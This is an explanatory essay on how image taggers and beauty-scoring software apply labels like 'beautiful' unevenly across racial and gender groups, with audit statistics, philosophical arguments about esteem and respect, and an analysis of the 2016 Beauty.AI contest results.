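# Uneven use of labels such as "beautiful" across social groups, and the harm to esteem and beauty standards

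## What evaluative labels are and how their use across groups is measured

An evaluative label is a word or score that expresses a favourable or unfavourable judgement, such as "beautiful", "attractive", "ugly" or 4 out of 5 for looks. Software now applies such labels to people, usually based on a photograph, and some systems give favourable labels more readily to certain racial, gender or national groups than to others. Critics say this lowers esteem for the less favoured groups and narrows the shared idea of a beautiful face. Assessing that claim requires some terms from research on fairness in machine learning and some simple arithmetic.

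### Tagging, scoring and ranking

An image tagger is software that labels a picture with descriptive words, called tags. Given a wedding snapshot, it might return "person", "dress", "smile" and "beautiful". *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts tagging with object recognition. A car's obstacle detector, for example, has to find every object and passes its results to another machine. A tagger picks out what is salient, and its output is mostly for people. Tags are used to describe images to blind users and to find pictures in photo apps and search engines. Each tag therefore reflects a judgment about what in the picture deserves a mention. Captioning systems write a whole sentence, which also ties the adjective to a particular person in the frame.

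A scoring model takes a face and returns a number, such as 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, that predicts the average score human raters would give. Ranking orders people against one another, as software did when it judged a beauty contest in 2016. Moving one entrant up a ranking moves another down, whereas a tagger can call everybody beautiful, or nobody.

### Why "beautiful" is unlike "hat"

The label "beautiful" expresses praise, and no fact in a photograph settles whether it is correct, whereas anyone can check a label such as "hat" by looking at the photograph.

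Many labels for people describe things a picture cannot show. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the 2,832 categories of person in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train vision systems. They marked 1,593 categories as offensive or sensitive, and judged only 158 of the remaining 1,239 to be visual. "Philanthropist", for example, is inoffensive, but nobody can identify a philanthropist from a photograph. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, included words about attractiveness in a list of things a picture cannot show, along with mood and ethnicity.

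The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) takes from Immanuel Kant the view that a judgment of beauty rests on a felt pleasure, unlike an empirical judgment such as "that is a hat". On this view, the person making the judgment also claims to be right and expects others to agree, which nobody does about a taste for a particular wine. Philosophers have not settled whether anything in the world backs up that claim. For measurement, it is enough that nobody has a set of correct labels to check against.

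How much people appear to agree about faces depends a good deal on the statistic used. Psychologists usually report Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and measures the reliability of a panel's average rating. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) points out that alpha rises with the number of raters even when the agreement between any two of them stays the same. In its standardised form, for k raters with an average pairwise correlation of r, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at a modest 0.3, ten raters produce an alpha of 0.81 and fifty produce 0.96, so the larger panel looks nearly unanimous even though its members agree no more closely than those of the smaller one.

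Studies that separate shared taste from private taste give more mixed results. Kramer and colleagues found that the two explained similar amounts of the variation in attractiveness ratings. They expected agreement to be highest for age and gender, because the face gives clearer cues to these. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* supports this with experiments in which shared judgment outweighed personal judgment for age and gender, while the two were about equal for attractiveness. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate faces and abstract paintings, and found that the private share was 40% for faces and 75% for the paintings. By contrast, Fiala (2026), in *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, reports very good general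 agreement on attractiveness between raters from different populations.

These studies suggest that taste in faces is far from arbitrary, but they mostly test whether raters rank the same faces in roughly the same order, and the faces often come from one group. Kramer and colleagues used 200 photographs of White celebrities, and nearly all their raters were White students. Such agreement does not show how the same raters would score one group relative to another, which is the comparison that matters when a system handles pictures of everyone. A beauty score is also only a prediction of how particular raters would judge a face. A model that gives a face 3.8 may predict its raters well, but a different panel might have given the same face 3.2.

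### Harm to a group's standing

Research on fairness in machine learning divides the harms that systems do to social groups into two classes, defined in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020). Allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. An example is a lender's model that rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. A search engine does this when it answers "doctor" with pictures of men.

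Blodgett and colleagues argue that researchers should treat representational harms, such as stereotyping, as harmful in their own right, and not only because an employer might act on a stereotype. Their reason is that the way people describe groups helps to keep some groups above others. In their survey of 146 papers on bias in language systems, 16% named an immediate representational harm alongside a more distant allocational one. Many of those papers used the imagined later effect to justify their focus, even when they did not measure it. Across the whole survey, 30 papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

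Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, gives that position a philosophical basis. Kong argues that most work on fair machine learning treats equality as a matter of how some good is distributed. This approach suits loans, but it has trouble explaining what is wrong with a system that reinforces a hierarchy of superior and inferior groups. For that, Kong turns to relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members deal with one another as equals. On this view, when a tagger rarely applies the word "beautiful" to a group, the complaint concerns where the pattern places that group in relation to others, not only how few compliments it receives.

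Katzman and colleagues name four kinds of representational harm that image taggers can do.

- Reifying means treating a social group as natural and fixed, with sharp edges. A tagger that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" takes for granted that there are two genders and that looks reveal which one a person has.
- Stereotyping means applying an over-general belief about a group. Some taggers have put "nurse" on pictures of female doctors.
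- Demeaning means presenting members of a group as less worthy of respect than others. The tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes does this, although the word is harmless on a picture of a Halloween party.
- Erasing means failing to recognise a group, or the things bound up with its identity. A tagger that leaves "person" off pictures of people in hijabs erases Muslims.

The uneven use of "beautiful" has been classed as a demeaning harm, but unlike other harms in that class, it can't be found in a single output. A racial slur is demeaning even when it is applied to only one picture, and so is the label "costume" on a picture of wedding clothes. Tagging a photograph "beautiful" is a compliment, and leaving the tag off another photograph is not demeaning in itself. Any harm lies only in how often the tag is given to one group compared with another.

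Later work has changed the categories. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, keep stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, but regard reifying as a consequence of those three. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators with participants from the Global South, sorts its findings into the same three categories. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) collects several rival definitions of erasure.

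Corvi and colleagues use speech act theory to distinguish what a system does from the effects that follow. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and the salt's arrival is an effect of that request. We can establish that someone made the request without knowing whether anyone passed the salt. Similarly, an auditor can count how often a tagger labels people "beautiful" without learning whether anyone came to think less of the people who didn't get the label. Their scheme covers individual outputs, and they acknowledge that it would need some adaptation to cover patterns across many outputs, such as the uneven use of "beautiful".

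### Counting the gap

Suppose an auditor gives a tagger 200 photographs of people from each of two groups, A and B, and the tagger applies "beautiful" to 60 photographs from group A and 30 from group B. The label rate, the share of a group's images that receive the label, is 60/200 = 30% for A and 30/200 = 15% for B. The rate gap can be expressed as a difference, 15 percentage points, or as a ratio, 15%/30% = one half.

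The ratio and the difference between two label rates can give quite different impressions. If 30% of group A and 15% of group B get the label, B's rate is half of A's and the difference is 15 percentage points. Rates of 2% and 1% have the same ratio, but they differ by only one point, and nearly everyone in both groups goes without the label. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the first example, 70% of group A and 85% of group B do not get the label, so B's rate of going without it is only about 1.2 times A's. An audit that reports both label rates lets readers calculate any of these comparisons.

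Chance also affects the gap, since another 200 photographs per group would have given somewhat different counts. A test of statistical significance estimates how often a gap this large would appear if the tagger treated the groups alike. For 60 against 30, that is roughly 3 times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation. Significance does not show whether the gap is big, because it depends on the number of photographs as well as on the gap, as two more invented audits show.

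| Photographs per group | Labelled "beautiful", A and B | Label rates | Difference | 95% confidence interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 and 30 | 30% and 15% | 15 points | 7 to 23 points |
| 20 | 6 and 3 | 30% and 15% | 15 points | −10 to 40 points |
| 200,000 | 60,000 and 59,000 | 30% and 29.5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 to 0.8 points |

The confidence interval is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. In the small audit it includes zero, so the result is not significant, even though the measured gap is as wide as in the first audit. In the huge audit the result is significant, but hardly anyone would notice the gap. If a report gave only significance, readers would conclude that the third tagger has a problem and the second does not. They would also be misled by a report that gave only size, because they would not see how uncertain a gap measured on twenty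 pictures is.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a captioning system failed to mention a person who was plainly in the picture, and compared the rates for people with darker and lighter skin. The difference was 0.0113 ± 0.0157, or 1.1 percentage points with an interval from about −0.4 to 2.7. This difference is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the system treats the two groups alike, since a gap of two points would also fit the data.

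When a model gives scores instead of labels, researchers can compare average scores across groups or, better, the whole distribution of scores. A model satisfies distributional parity when its scores have the same distribution in every group, though whether it should is a separate question. As Kong notes, following earlier work on measurement, nobody observes fairness directly. Researchers infer it from statistics chosen to represent it, and their choice of statistics reflects a view about which inequalities matter.

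### Five approaches, and the missing answer sheet

Counting label rates is one approach among five that Katzman and colleagues found in the research on image tagging.

- Incidence-based approaches look for tags, images or pairings that the auditor has ruled out in advance, so a single "beautiful" would count for anyone who thinks software should not appraise looks at all.
- Distribution-based approaches compare how tags fall across groups, as in the example of 60 and 30.
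- Performance-based approaches compare how accurate the system is for each group, for instance whether it applies "human" more reliably to white people than to others.
- Perturbation-based approaches change one thing in a picture and see whether the tags change, as when an auditor digitally adds a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, and the tagger returns "costume".
- Internals-based approaches examine the model itself, for example with a map of the regions of a picture that most influenced a tag.

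Performance-based approaches suit labels such as "hat" or "doctor" but are harder to apply to "beautiful". Accuracy is agreement with the ground truth, the set of answers that the auditor treats as correct, and for beauty the only candidates are human opinions. Wang and colleagues concede a version of this problem in their own study, since scoring a system against human-written captions assumes that there is a correct way to caption an image, when no such way exists.

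In the invented audit, suppose a panel of raters had looked at the same 400 photographs and called 60 people in group A and 30 in group B beautiful, and suppose the tagger picked out exactly those people. Its accuracy would be 100% in both groups, so a performance-based audit would find no disparity, even though the 15-point gap between the groups would remain. The audit would show only that the tagger's labels match the panel's judgments.

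Human labels are still useful for finding out where a gap comes from, whether or not the raters were right. If raters called 28% of group A and 20% of group B beautiful, and a tagger trained on their answers called 30% and 15% beautiful, the tagger widened the gap from 8 points to 15.

Perturbation also requires no ground-truth labels, and it helps with a weakness of plain counting. Two sets of photographs may differ in lighting, pose, age or the number of smiles, and any of these could explain part of a gap in label rates. An auditor can rule out these explanations by altering skin tone in a picture, to the extent that the edit leaves everything else unchanged.

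Katzman and colleagues conclude that no single approach is definitive, and that the choice of approach does not reveal which harm the auditor had in mind. For example, if a tagger labels white people "beautiful" twice as often as Black people, the natural complaint is that it demeans Black people. Some taggers have also tended to give men tags about their professions and women tags about their appearance. If one of these taggers labels women "beautiful" twice as often as men, the ratio is the same, but the likely complaint is stereotyping, and it comes from women, the group with the higher rate.

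## The argument that withholding "beautiful" lowers a group's esteem

Katzman and colleagues make their case against the uneven use of "beautiful" in one sentence. They write that when a tagger applies the word to fewer pictures of one group, it casts that group as "worthy of less esteem" and reinforces harmful beliefs about which visual features are beautiful. They don't explain how the tagging leads to these harms, and the only source they cite is a 2016 news report in *The Guardian* about a single beauty contest judged by software. Such a report can show that the software rated some entrants above others, but not that anyone thought less of a group afterwards.

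### The argument in steps

1. A system calls people in one group "beautiful" less often than people in another, although the photographs are comparable.
2. "Beautiful" expresses esteem, which is favourable regard for some quality a person has.
3. Taken together, the system's labels therefore place one group below the other in esteem.
4. People absorb this ranking and come to think less of the lower group, or of themselves. Alternatively, the ranking wrongs the group even if nobody's opinion changes.
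5. Lower standing harms the members of a group.

The two halves of the fourth step need different kinds of support. Psychologists can test whether people absorb a ranking, but whether a ranking can wrong people who never feel its effects is a question for moral philosophy. The last step needs the least defence. Katzman and colleagues hold that damage to a group's standing affects all its members, so a Black woman whom the tagger labels "beautiful" still loses something when it withholds the label from other Black women.

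### Comparable photographs and common taste

An auditor can match photographs for things such as lighting and pose, but not for beauty, which has no agreed measure. "Comparable" photographs can therefore only be ones that are alike in everything except the features that mark people as members of a group, such as skin colour or the shape of the nose. Someone who thinks narrow noses are more beautiful could accept the auditor's figures and deny that they show any fault. So the first step rests on the moral assumption that features typical of a race should not decide who gets praise. Many people would accept that assumption, but an audit cannot establish it.

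Defenders of a tagger may reply that it learned from human raters, so its labels only reflect what people find attractive. They may also argue that evolution gave everyone these preferences. *Lookism* (2026), a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy on unjust treatment because of appearance, answers that a preference is not good just because it is natural. Adults routinely train children out of natural behaviour, and much of morality exists to restrain natural tendencies.

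Still, accuracy is sometimes a good defence. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives the example of a system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy. If this unflattering association describes the economy correctly, it may help officials design better policy, and removing it could lead to loans for people who lack the support to manage them. Similarly, a researcher might use a beauty model to document how strongly the raters in some city prefer light skin. The researcher would present the scores as those raters' opinions, whereas a photo app shows the word "beautiful" with no rater attached. The missing attribution makes the label seem neutral and objective, an effect Chien and Danks also observe in language models, which mostly give answers without attribution.

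The appeal to common taste gives a reason to expect that the tagger adds little harm of its own, though it does not justify the tagger. *Lookism* quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who holds that discrimination is wrong, when it is, because it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. If everyone already learns the same ranking of faces from films, advertisements and neighbours, one more tagger may leave the disfavoured group hardly any worse off. Chien and Danks make the related complaint that research on representational harm often leaves it unclear whether a system's outputs cause an inequality or only reflect one.

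### What the word expresses, and who sees the pattern

The philosopher Heather Widdows argues in *Perfect Me* that people have largely stopped separating a person's looks from the person. As the University of Birmingham (2019) summarises the book, beauty has become an ethical ideal for very many people, and someone who does not attain a "perfect", "good enough" or "normal" body feels like a failure in general. Where people think this way, calling a face beautiful also praises the person who has it. Otherwise, one could say that the word praises only the person's features, just as calling a sunset beautiful expresses no esteem for the sunset.

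A reviewer of *Perfect Me* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* is unsure how much this ideal demands. If it requires everyone to be as beautiful as possible, then not being called "beautiful" is a kind of failure. The reviewer finds it more reasonable to suppose that people must only reach some minimum. In that case, a woman whose photograph is tagged "person", "dress" and "smile" has not fallen short, and the label to worry about is "ugly".

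Software holds nobody in esteem, but its labels may still express it. Corvi and colleagues argue that the meaning of an output comes from the person who reads it. People understand a system's words by the ordinary conventions of language, so they take "beautiful" on a photograph as praise. This explanation works when a tag appears, but when the tag is missing, readers have nothing to interpret unless they can compare the picture with others.

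Most users cannot make that comparison because they never see the label rates. Someone with 500 pictures of her own family, most of them of one race, has no other group to compare them with, so she cannot see a gap of 15 percentage points across millions of albums. I don't think this objection is weak for private albums.

 

Search results can make uneven labelling visible to users without any statistics. Suppose a picture library holds 1,000 portraits from each of two groups, and its tagger calls 30% of group A and 15% of group B beautiful. A search for "beautiful" returns 300 faces from A and 150 from B, so group A makes up half of the library but two thirds of the results. Chien and Danks add that effects too small to matter for one person can matter across a group, and that people tend to take repeated information for truth. It is a guess that the second effect applies here, because no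 single tag contains the claim that one group is more beautiful than another.

### A tagger whose output nobody reads

A company could run a tagger on its archive every night and delete the tags each morning before anyone sees them. If the tagger labels 30% of the white faces and 15% of the Black faces "beautiful," an audit would find the same gap as if a million people used it.

Chien and Danks locate representational harm in changes to how people think and feel, so on their account the nightly tagger harms nobody. They treat behaviour, such as an insult or a refusal to hire, as only a sign of those changes. In one of their examples, a bank's system marks an applicant as a credit risk but approves the loan, and the applicant may still come away with a lower opinion of themselves. Similarly, a girl who notices which faces an app labels "beautiful" might give up the idea of becoming an actor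 without anyone else noticing.

This helps critics of a tagger, who do not have to find an act of discrimination that it caused, but they must show that somebody's mind changed. Chien and Danks concede that this is hard. Researchers would have to question people before and after they use a system, perhaps follow them for years, and then separate the system's influence from everything else. Some philosophers give a reason to expect such changes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition*, theorists of recognition hold that how others regard us can help form our sense of who we are. But their claim is about regard from other people, and extending it to labels from a machine requires a further argument.

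Corvi and colleagues seem to give two answers about the nightly tagger. They say that a harmful output entrenches a social hierarchy at the moment the system generates it, which would make the tagger harmful even if nobody opened the disk. But they also say that an output's meaning depends on a human who takes it in. On that view, unread tags mean nothing, and it is hard to see how meaningless tags could entrench a hierarchy. Their account makes more sense if it assumes an audience.

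The legal scholar Deborah Hellman offers a way to criticize the tagger without showing that it has any effect. In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, she argues that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans any of them, which depends on the society around it. A review of the book in Times Higher Education gives the example of an admissions officer who rejects applicants such as David and Denise because of the first letter of their names. On Hellman's view, the officer has not demeaned them, because the rule is too isolated to have any social "traction". The reviewer regards this as a serious flaw, since people readily invent new distinctions that soon become cruel.

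Race has enough social significance that Hellman's account could apply to the nightly tagger if somebody is responsible for it. A company that knows about the gap and leaves the program running might be showing contempt, much like a man who writes insults in a diary and then burns it. In *What's Wrong with Lookism?*, the political philosopher Andrew Mason allows for such cases. In a passage that *Lookism* quotes, he says discrimination may be wrong because it is disrespectful or deliberately unfair, because it contributes to unjust effects, or for some combination of these reasons. *Lookism* adopts a narrower definition that requires harm, partly because people who disagree about politics can all accept it. It also notes that philosophers dispute whether harmless discrimination is serious enough to justify regulation.

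Running the nightly tagger may therefore be morally wrong, but it doesn't harm a group's standing, because standing depends on what people think. The case for changing a company's tagger is much stronger if people read the tags.

### Less esteem and less respect

Katzman and colleagues define demeaning in terms of respect, but their sentence about "beautiful" mentions esteem, which is different. Stephen Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains, draws the standard distinction. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act. When that fact is that someone is a person, many philosophers hold that we owe this respect to everybody equally. Appraisal respect means thinking highly of someone, and it comes in degrees. Darwall ties it to moral character. Esteem is broader,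 and people can earn it with a good singing voice or a handsome face.

A defender of a tagger has a strong objection to this argument. Nobody has a right to other people's admiration, and a person can think a stranger plain while fully respecting their rights. Mason (2025), in *Bodily Appearance, Respect for Persons, and Protecting the Vulnerable*, accepts much of this and compares judgements of looks to judgements of skill. An employer who values one worker's skills above another's does not generally treat the less skilled worker as a moral inferior.

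Mason also describes how low esteem can turn into disrespect. In a society that prized intelligence above every other trait, calling someone unintelligent might convey that they count for less morally. He uses a list of conditions from the philosopher Carina Fourie to identify when this is likely. The left column below paraphrases her conditions, and the right column applies them to a tagger that labels Black people "beautiful" less often than white people.

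| Low esteem is more likely to become low moral status when... | The tagger |
|---|---|
| people express it in a humiliating way | Mostly not, since a missing tag is not an insult |
| its grounds are connected with membership of a disadvantaged group | Yes |
| a few rankings dominate, and only some people can do well in them | True of looks in general, though one tagger adds little |
| institutions such as the state endorse the ranking | Partly, if a large company supplies the tags |
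| some people have no real chance to gain esteem | Yes, if the tag depends on skin colour or bone structure |
| success in one ranking brings success in others | True of looks, because people credit attractive faces with unrelated virtues |
| the ranking affects many areas of life | True of looks, but for the tags it depends on who uses them |

Mason concludes that rankings by looks meet several of these conditions and so tend to create some differences in perceived moral status. He does not think that judgements of someone's looks always have this effect or are always disrespectful. In *What's wrong with everyday lookism?*, Mason (2021) similarly considers the habit of commenting on other people's appearance wrongful in many cases, for instance when the comments are demeaning.

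A gap in how often a tagger applies "beautiful" can thus be demeaning for one pair of groups and harmless for another. If a tagger called left-handed people beautiful half as often as right-handed people, the result would be strange, but handedness has little to do with anyone's rank in society today. Katzman and colleagues' claim is well supported in the case of race only if we add a premise, missing from their sentence, about the society in which people use the tagger.

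### Why extra compliments do not raise women's standing

Katzman and colleagues class it as stereotyping when taggers label women's looks more often than men's. If the word "beautiful" raised a group's standing, this pattern would place women above men, and hardly anyone believes it does.

Corvi and colleagues count two kinds of remark as demeaning even though they may sound flattering. Objectifying remarks reduce people to their bodies, as when someone says that a group's members are "all legs". Glorifying remarks reduce people to one admirable trait, such as bravery in adversity.

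Clara Lingle's *Rethinking Respect* helps explain why someone can be praised without being respected. Lingle, a philosopher, can see that Carolina Herrera is an excellent fashion designer but reports not respecting her as one. For Lingle, respecting someone involves valuing their perspective and being inclined to see things from it. Calling a woman beautiful gives nobody a reason to consider her perspective, so she can receive any number of such compliments without gaining respect.

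The esteem argument still holds if we compare people society judges by the same standard. Women of different races are all expected to be beautiful. When a tagger withholds "beautiful" from Black women, they still face that expectation but get less credit for meeting it. Mason argues more generally in *What's Wrong with Lookism?* that appearance norms often weigh more heavily on disadvantaged groups, so rewarding people who meet those norms can make existing injustices worse.

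Auditors should therefore compare races separately for women and men. Suppose a tagger labels 40% of white women, 20% of Black women and 5% of men of either race "beautiful". With equal numbers of women and men, the combined rates are 22.5% for white people and 12.5% for Black people. Combining the sexes shrinks the 20-point gap among women to 10 points and hides the fact that Black women, but not Black men, receive the label less often than their white counterparts.

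### Equal rates for one kind of face

A developer could adjust a tagger to label 30% of every racial group beautiful, but the tagger might still apply the label only to the people with the lightest skin and narrowest features in each group. Out of 200 Black people, it would label 60 beautiful, all of them light-skinned, and the other 140 would get no compliment.

An auditor who compares label rates across races finds no gap, so the esteem argument fails at its first step. But anyone who browses the photographs labeled "beautiful" will see the same kind of face over and over. The other half of Katzman and colleagues' sentence describes this harm, which concerns beliefs about which features count as beautiful. It affects darker-skinned and broader-featured people within every group, and an auditor could detect it by comparing label rates across skin tones within each group.

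The reverse can also happen. A tagger might label 30% of white people and 15% of Black people "beautiful", while choosing faces with a wide range of skin tones and features in both groups. Its users would see many ways to be beautiful but fewer Black people among the examples. This raises the problem of esteem but narrows the beauty standard much less. A developer who fixes one of these problems may not fix the other.

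In the interview *What Beauty Demands* (2019), Widdows describes something close to the equal-rates tagger. She says more skin colours and body shapes are now shown, but only within a very small range. For example, a model can be very big as long as she is also firm and smooth. Widdows does not regard the emerging global ideal as simply Western. *Lookism* lists its features as thinness, firmness, smoothness and youth, none of which belongs to a particular race. A narrow standard can therefore hurt people of every race, such as those with wrinkles or scars, without ranking one race below another.

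The imagined tagger adds a racial element, because light skin and narrow features are more common in some groups than in others. People who use the slogan "Black is beautiful", which Paul C. Taylor took as the title of his 2016 book on Black aesthetics, are praising dark skin and tightly curled hair, so a developer cannot satisfy them by filling a quota with the lightest-skinned Black faces.

### Whether more even praise would be enough

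A tagger that applied labels such as "beautiful" equally to all groups and all kinds of face would still be rating people by their looks. Some critics would object to that more than to any unequal labelling. The two objections are compatible. A school that graded pupils on their appearance would wrong all of them, and it would further wrong Black pupils if it gave them lower grades.

More praise can also do harm. Chien and Danks reject the idea that a system's designers can cancel a negative association by adding positive ones. They point to "model minority" stereotypes, which associate a group with success but can increase its members' stress and lower their self-esteem.

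Mason's 2025 paper groups the alternatives using the philosopher Matteo Ravasio's distinction between redistributive and revisionary approaches. Redistributive approaches make beauty norms more inclusive or help more people to meet them, and equal label rates would be an example. Revisionary approaches replace the norms. Sherri Irvin, for instance, recommends "aesthetic exploration", enjoying what is unusual or surprising about a body without deciding whether it is beautiful. James Partridge, who founded a British charity for people with facial differences, hoped for societies that would delight in every face and rank none above another. Clare Chambers makes the weaker demand that we treat nobody's body as inadequate, which does not require us to celebrate anyone's appearance.

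Mason doubts that people have a duty to stop judging looks. They would have to give up, or at least keep quiet about, their appreciation of beautiful bodies, which he considers a real sacrifice. To justify it, one would have to show that it serves an important enough value, that it serves that value well, and that no method requiring less sacrifice would do. These conditions are much easier to meet for software. If a tagger stops using the word "beautiful", its users can still admire whomever they like. The change mainly hurts people who depend on the tags, such as a blind user who wants to know how a wedding portrait looks to the other guests.

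## The Beauty.AI contest of 2016

Katzman and colleagues cite a news report about Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest in which software picked the winners. Its organiser, Youth Laboratories, was a six-person company developing technology to evaluate beauty and youthfulness, according to Business Insider's *Here are the winners of the first beauty contest judged by AI* (2016). The first contest had over 5,000 entrants and attracted little criticism. The second opened in April 2016, and its results came out in August.

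Entrants used a phone app to send in selfies without make-up, glasses or beards. More than 6,000 people from over 100 countries applied, according to The Next Web's *The first AI-judged beauty contest taught us one thing* (2016). Of the 44 winners, a handful were Asian, one was black and the rest were white.

The winners competed in separate groups. TechSpot reports five male and five female winners from five age categories. If that means five of each sex in every category, there were 50 places, six of which stayed empty. The empty places were probably in the older categories, since the organisers' announcement of the first results, *Beauty.AI 1.0 Announces the First Humans Judged by a Robot Jury* (2016), says some groups over 50 lacked qualified entries.

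### Five programs and the ways skin colour could enter

The organisers called their five scoring programs robot judges. Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016) reports that the programs did not evaluate skin colour, but the sociologist Ruha Benjamin writes in *Race After Technology* (2019) that they assessed skin colour and ethnicity, among other things. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because one program scored pigmentation and another compared people within racial groups.

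Alex Zhavoronkov, the contest's chief science officer, told Motherboard that the algorithms sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people if the lighting was too dim. This was the most direct effect of skin colour on the results that anyone connected with the contest described.

RYNKL scored wrinkles relative to the entrant's age group. Konstantin Kiselev, the company's chief technology officer, said its training database had many more white people than Indian people, so the algorithm was possibly biased. He did not say in which direction. A program that learned wrinkles from pale faces might mistake shadows on a dark face for wrinkles, but it might also miss real wrinkles and score the person too well.

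PIMPL looked for pimples and uneven pigmentation. Digital Trends' *How a beauty contest judged by robots* (2016) quotes a description of PIMPL's method as "advanced blob detection", which means finding patches that differ from the skin around them. The method needs a threshold for how different a patch must be, and a threshold that works on light skin may count too many or too few blemishes on dark skin.

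The likely direction of error is clearer for Symmetry Master, which compared the two sides of the face. A program of this kind usually must first locate points such as the corners of the eyes. If it places them less accurately on dark faces, it will tend to measure those faces as less symmetrical than they are, because a misplaced point on a perfectly symmetrical face can only make it look lopsided.

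AntiAgeist compared an entrant's real age with the age a neural network estimated from the photograph, and gave younger-looking faces better scores. Business Insider reports that among the five winning women aged 18 to 29, the best score went to an 18-year-old whose age the program estimated as 13. A network trained on few faces from some group could misjudge their ages, which would improve their scores if the estimates were too low and worsen them if the estimates were too high.

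The fifth program, MADIS, scored people by their similarity to models within their own racial group. This seems to protect entrants from losing points for not resembling models of another race, but only if the program assigns each entrant to the right group. If it classified an Indian entrant as white, it would compare that person with the wrong models.

Even if the program assigns an entrant to the correct race, the entrant may look less like a model if the database holds few models of that race. Suppose that each facial measurement varies around the group's true average with variance σ², and that the program compares an entrant with the average of n models. The models' average will differ slightly from the true one, so an ordinary entrant's expected squared distance from it is σ²(1 + 1/n). CEW's *Are you ready to let a robot judge your looks?* gives 905 as the number of models and actors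 behind the contest's "ideal beauty". If 75% of them were white and 5% Black, and the program divided them evenly by sex and five age groups, it would compare a white entrant with the average of about 68 people's faces and a Black entrant with the average of four or five. The expected squared distance is 1.01σ² for n = 68 and 1.25σ² for n = 4, so the Black entrant would look less like a model only because the database contained fewer Black models.

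These shares are invented. The organisers could have corrected the problem by ranking entrants within each racial group before comparing them across groups. Even then, the program's scores would have reflected the taste of the people who cast the models. If agencies mostly hire Black models with light skin, a dark-skinned Black entrant will be far from the average Black model.

### Two explanations from the organisers

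The company gave two explanations. Zhavoronkov told Motherboard that some population groups had too few samples to train the networks properly. Cosmetics Business' *‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar* reports that Anastasia Georgievskaya, who managed the project, instead blamed the small number of entries from some ethnic groups. Kiselev said that 75% of entrants were European and white, 7% were from India and 1% were from Africa. He thought that few people in India and Africa had heard of the contest.

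Outside commentators focused on the training data. Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* quotes Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who had written that a system trained on overwhelmingly white photographs "will have a harder time recognizing non-white faces". Her point is about recognition in general and does not establish whether a poorly recognised face gets a worse beauty score. Benjamin stresses that the software learned from images people had already labelled. However, most of the five programs, unlike the facial beauty scorers discussed later, seem to have measured particular features instead of learning from beauty ratings.

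The share of white applicants affects the number of white winners. If three quarters of the entrants are white, even a lottery will produce mostly white winners. Quartz also argues that the share theoretically shouldn't matter, because the programs only process pixels, but this is true only of an individual's score.

### How unusual the number of white winners was

If 75% of entrants were white, chance alone would give an average of 33 white winners out of 44. Reports differ on the actual number. Quartz counts 36. Motherboard, the fullest contemporary report available, describes all the winners as white except for six Asians, which makes 38, and adds that only one winner had visibly dark skin. Privacy International's *AI-judged beauty contest picks disproportionate number of white winners* counts that person among the six, but if the dark-skinned winner was a seventh person, there were 37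 white winners.

We can estimate how unusual these counts are by treating each winner as an independent draw from the entrants and assuming that 75% of entrants were white. The chance of exactly k white winners is then C(44, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(44 − k), where C(44, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 44. Summing this from k = 38 to 44 gives a 5.2% chance of at least 38 white winners. The table also gives these chances for the other counts and for slightly different shares of white entrants, because "European and white" is a loose description and might leave out white Americans.

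| White winners | Chance if 70% of entrants were white | If 75% were | If 80% were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 or more | 5.6% | 19% | 47% |
| 37 or more | 2.6% | 11% | 32% |
| 38 or more | 1.0% | 5.2% | 20% |

Given the reported share of entrants, even the highest count of white winners falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, and the other two counts fall well short. The test is lenient because it checks only for an excess of white winners. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the probabilities in the middle column.

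The age categories add further uncertainty. Each category had its own winners, so older people may have made up a much larger share of the winners than of the entrants. For example, if one entrant in 16 was over 50, and 90% of these older entrants and 74% of the younger ones were white, the white share of all entrants would still be 75%. But if 14 of the 44 winners came from the older categories, the expected number of white winners would rise to about 35, and the chance of 38 or more would rise from 5% to 15%.

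None of this shows that the programs were fair. With 38 white winners, a white entrant was about 2.1 times as likely to win as anyone else. That would be a serious gap if it were real, but 44 winners are too few to measure it. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.9 to 5, so the results are consistent both with no racial bias and with white entrants being several times as likely to win as everyone else.

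### Why dark-skinned entrants need a separate calculation

A contest with 33 white winners, 11 East Asian winners and no dark-skinned ones would match the 75% share exactly. The calculation above would reveal no problem, even though the programs might have rejected every dark-skinned entrant. Counting white winners therefore cannot test the charge that made the headlines, that the software was biased against dark skin.

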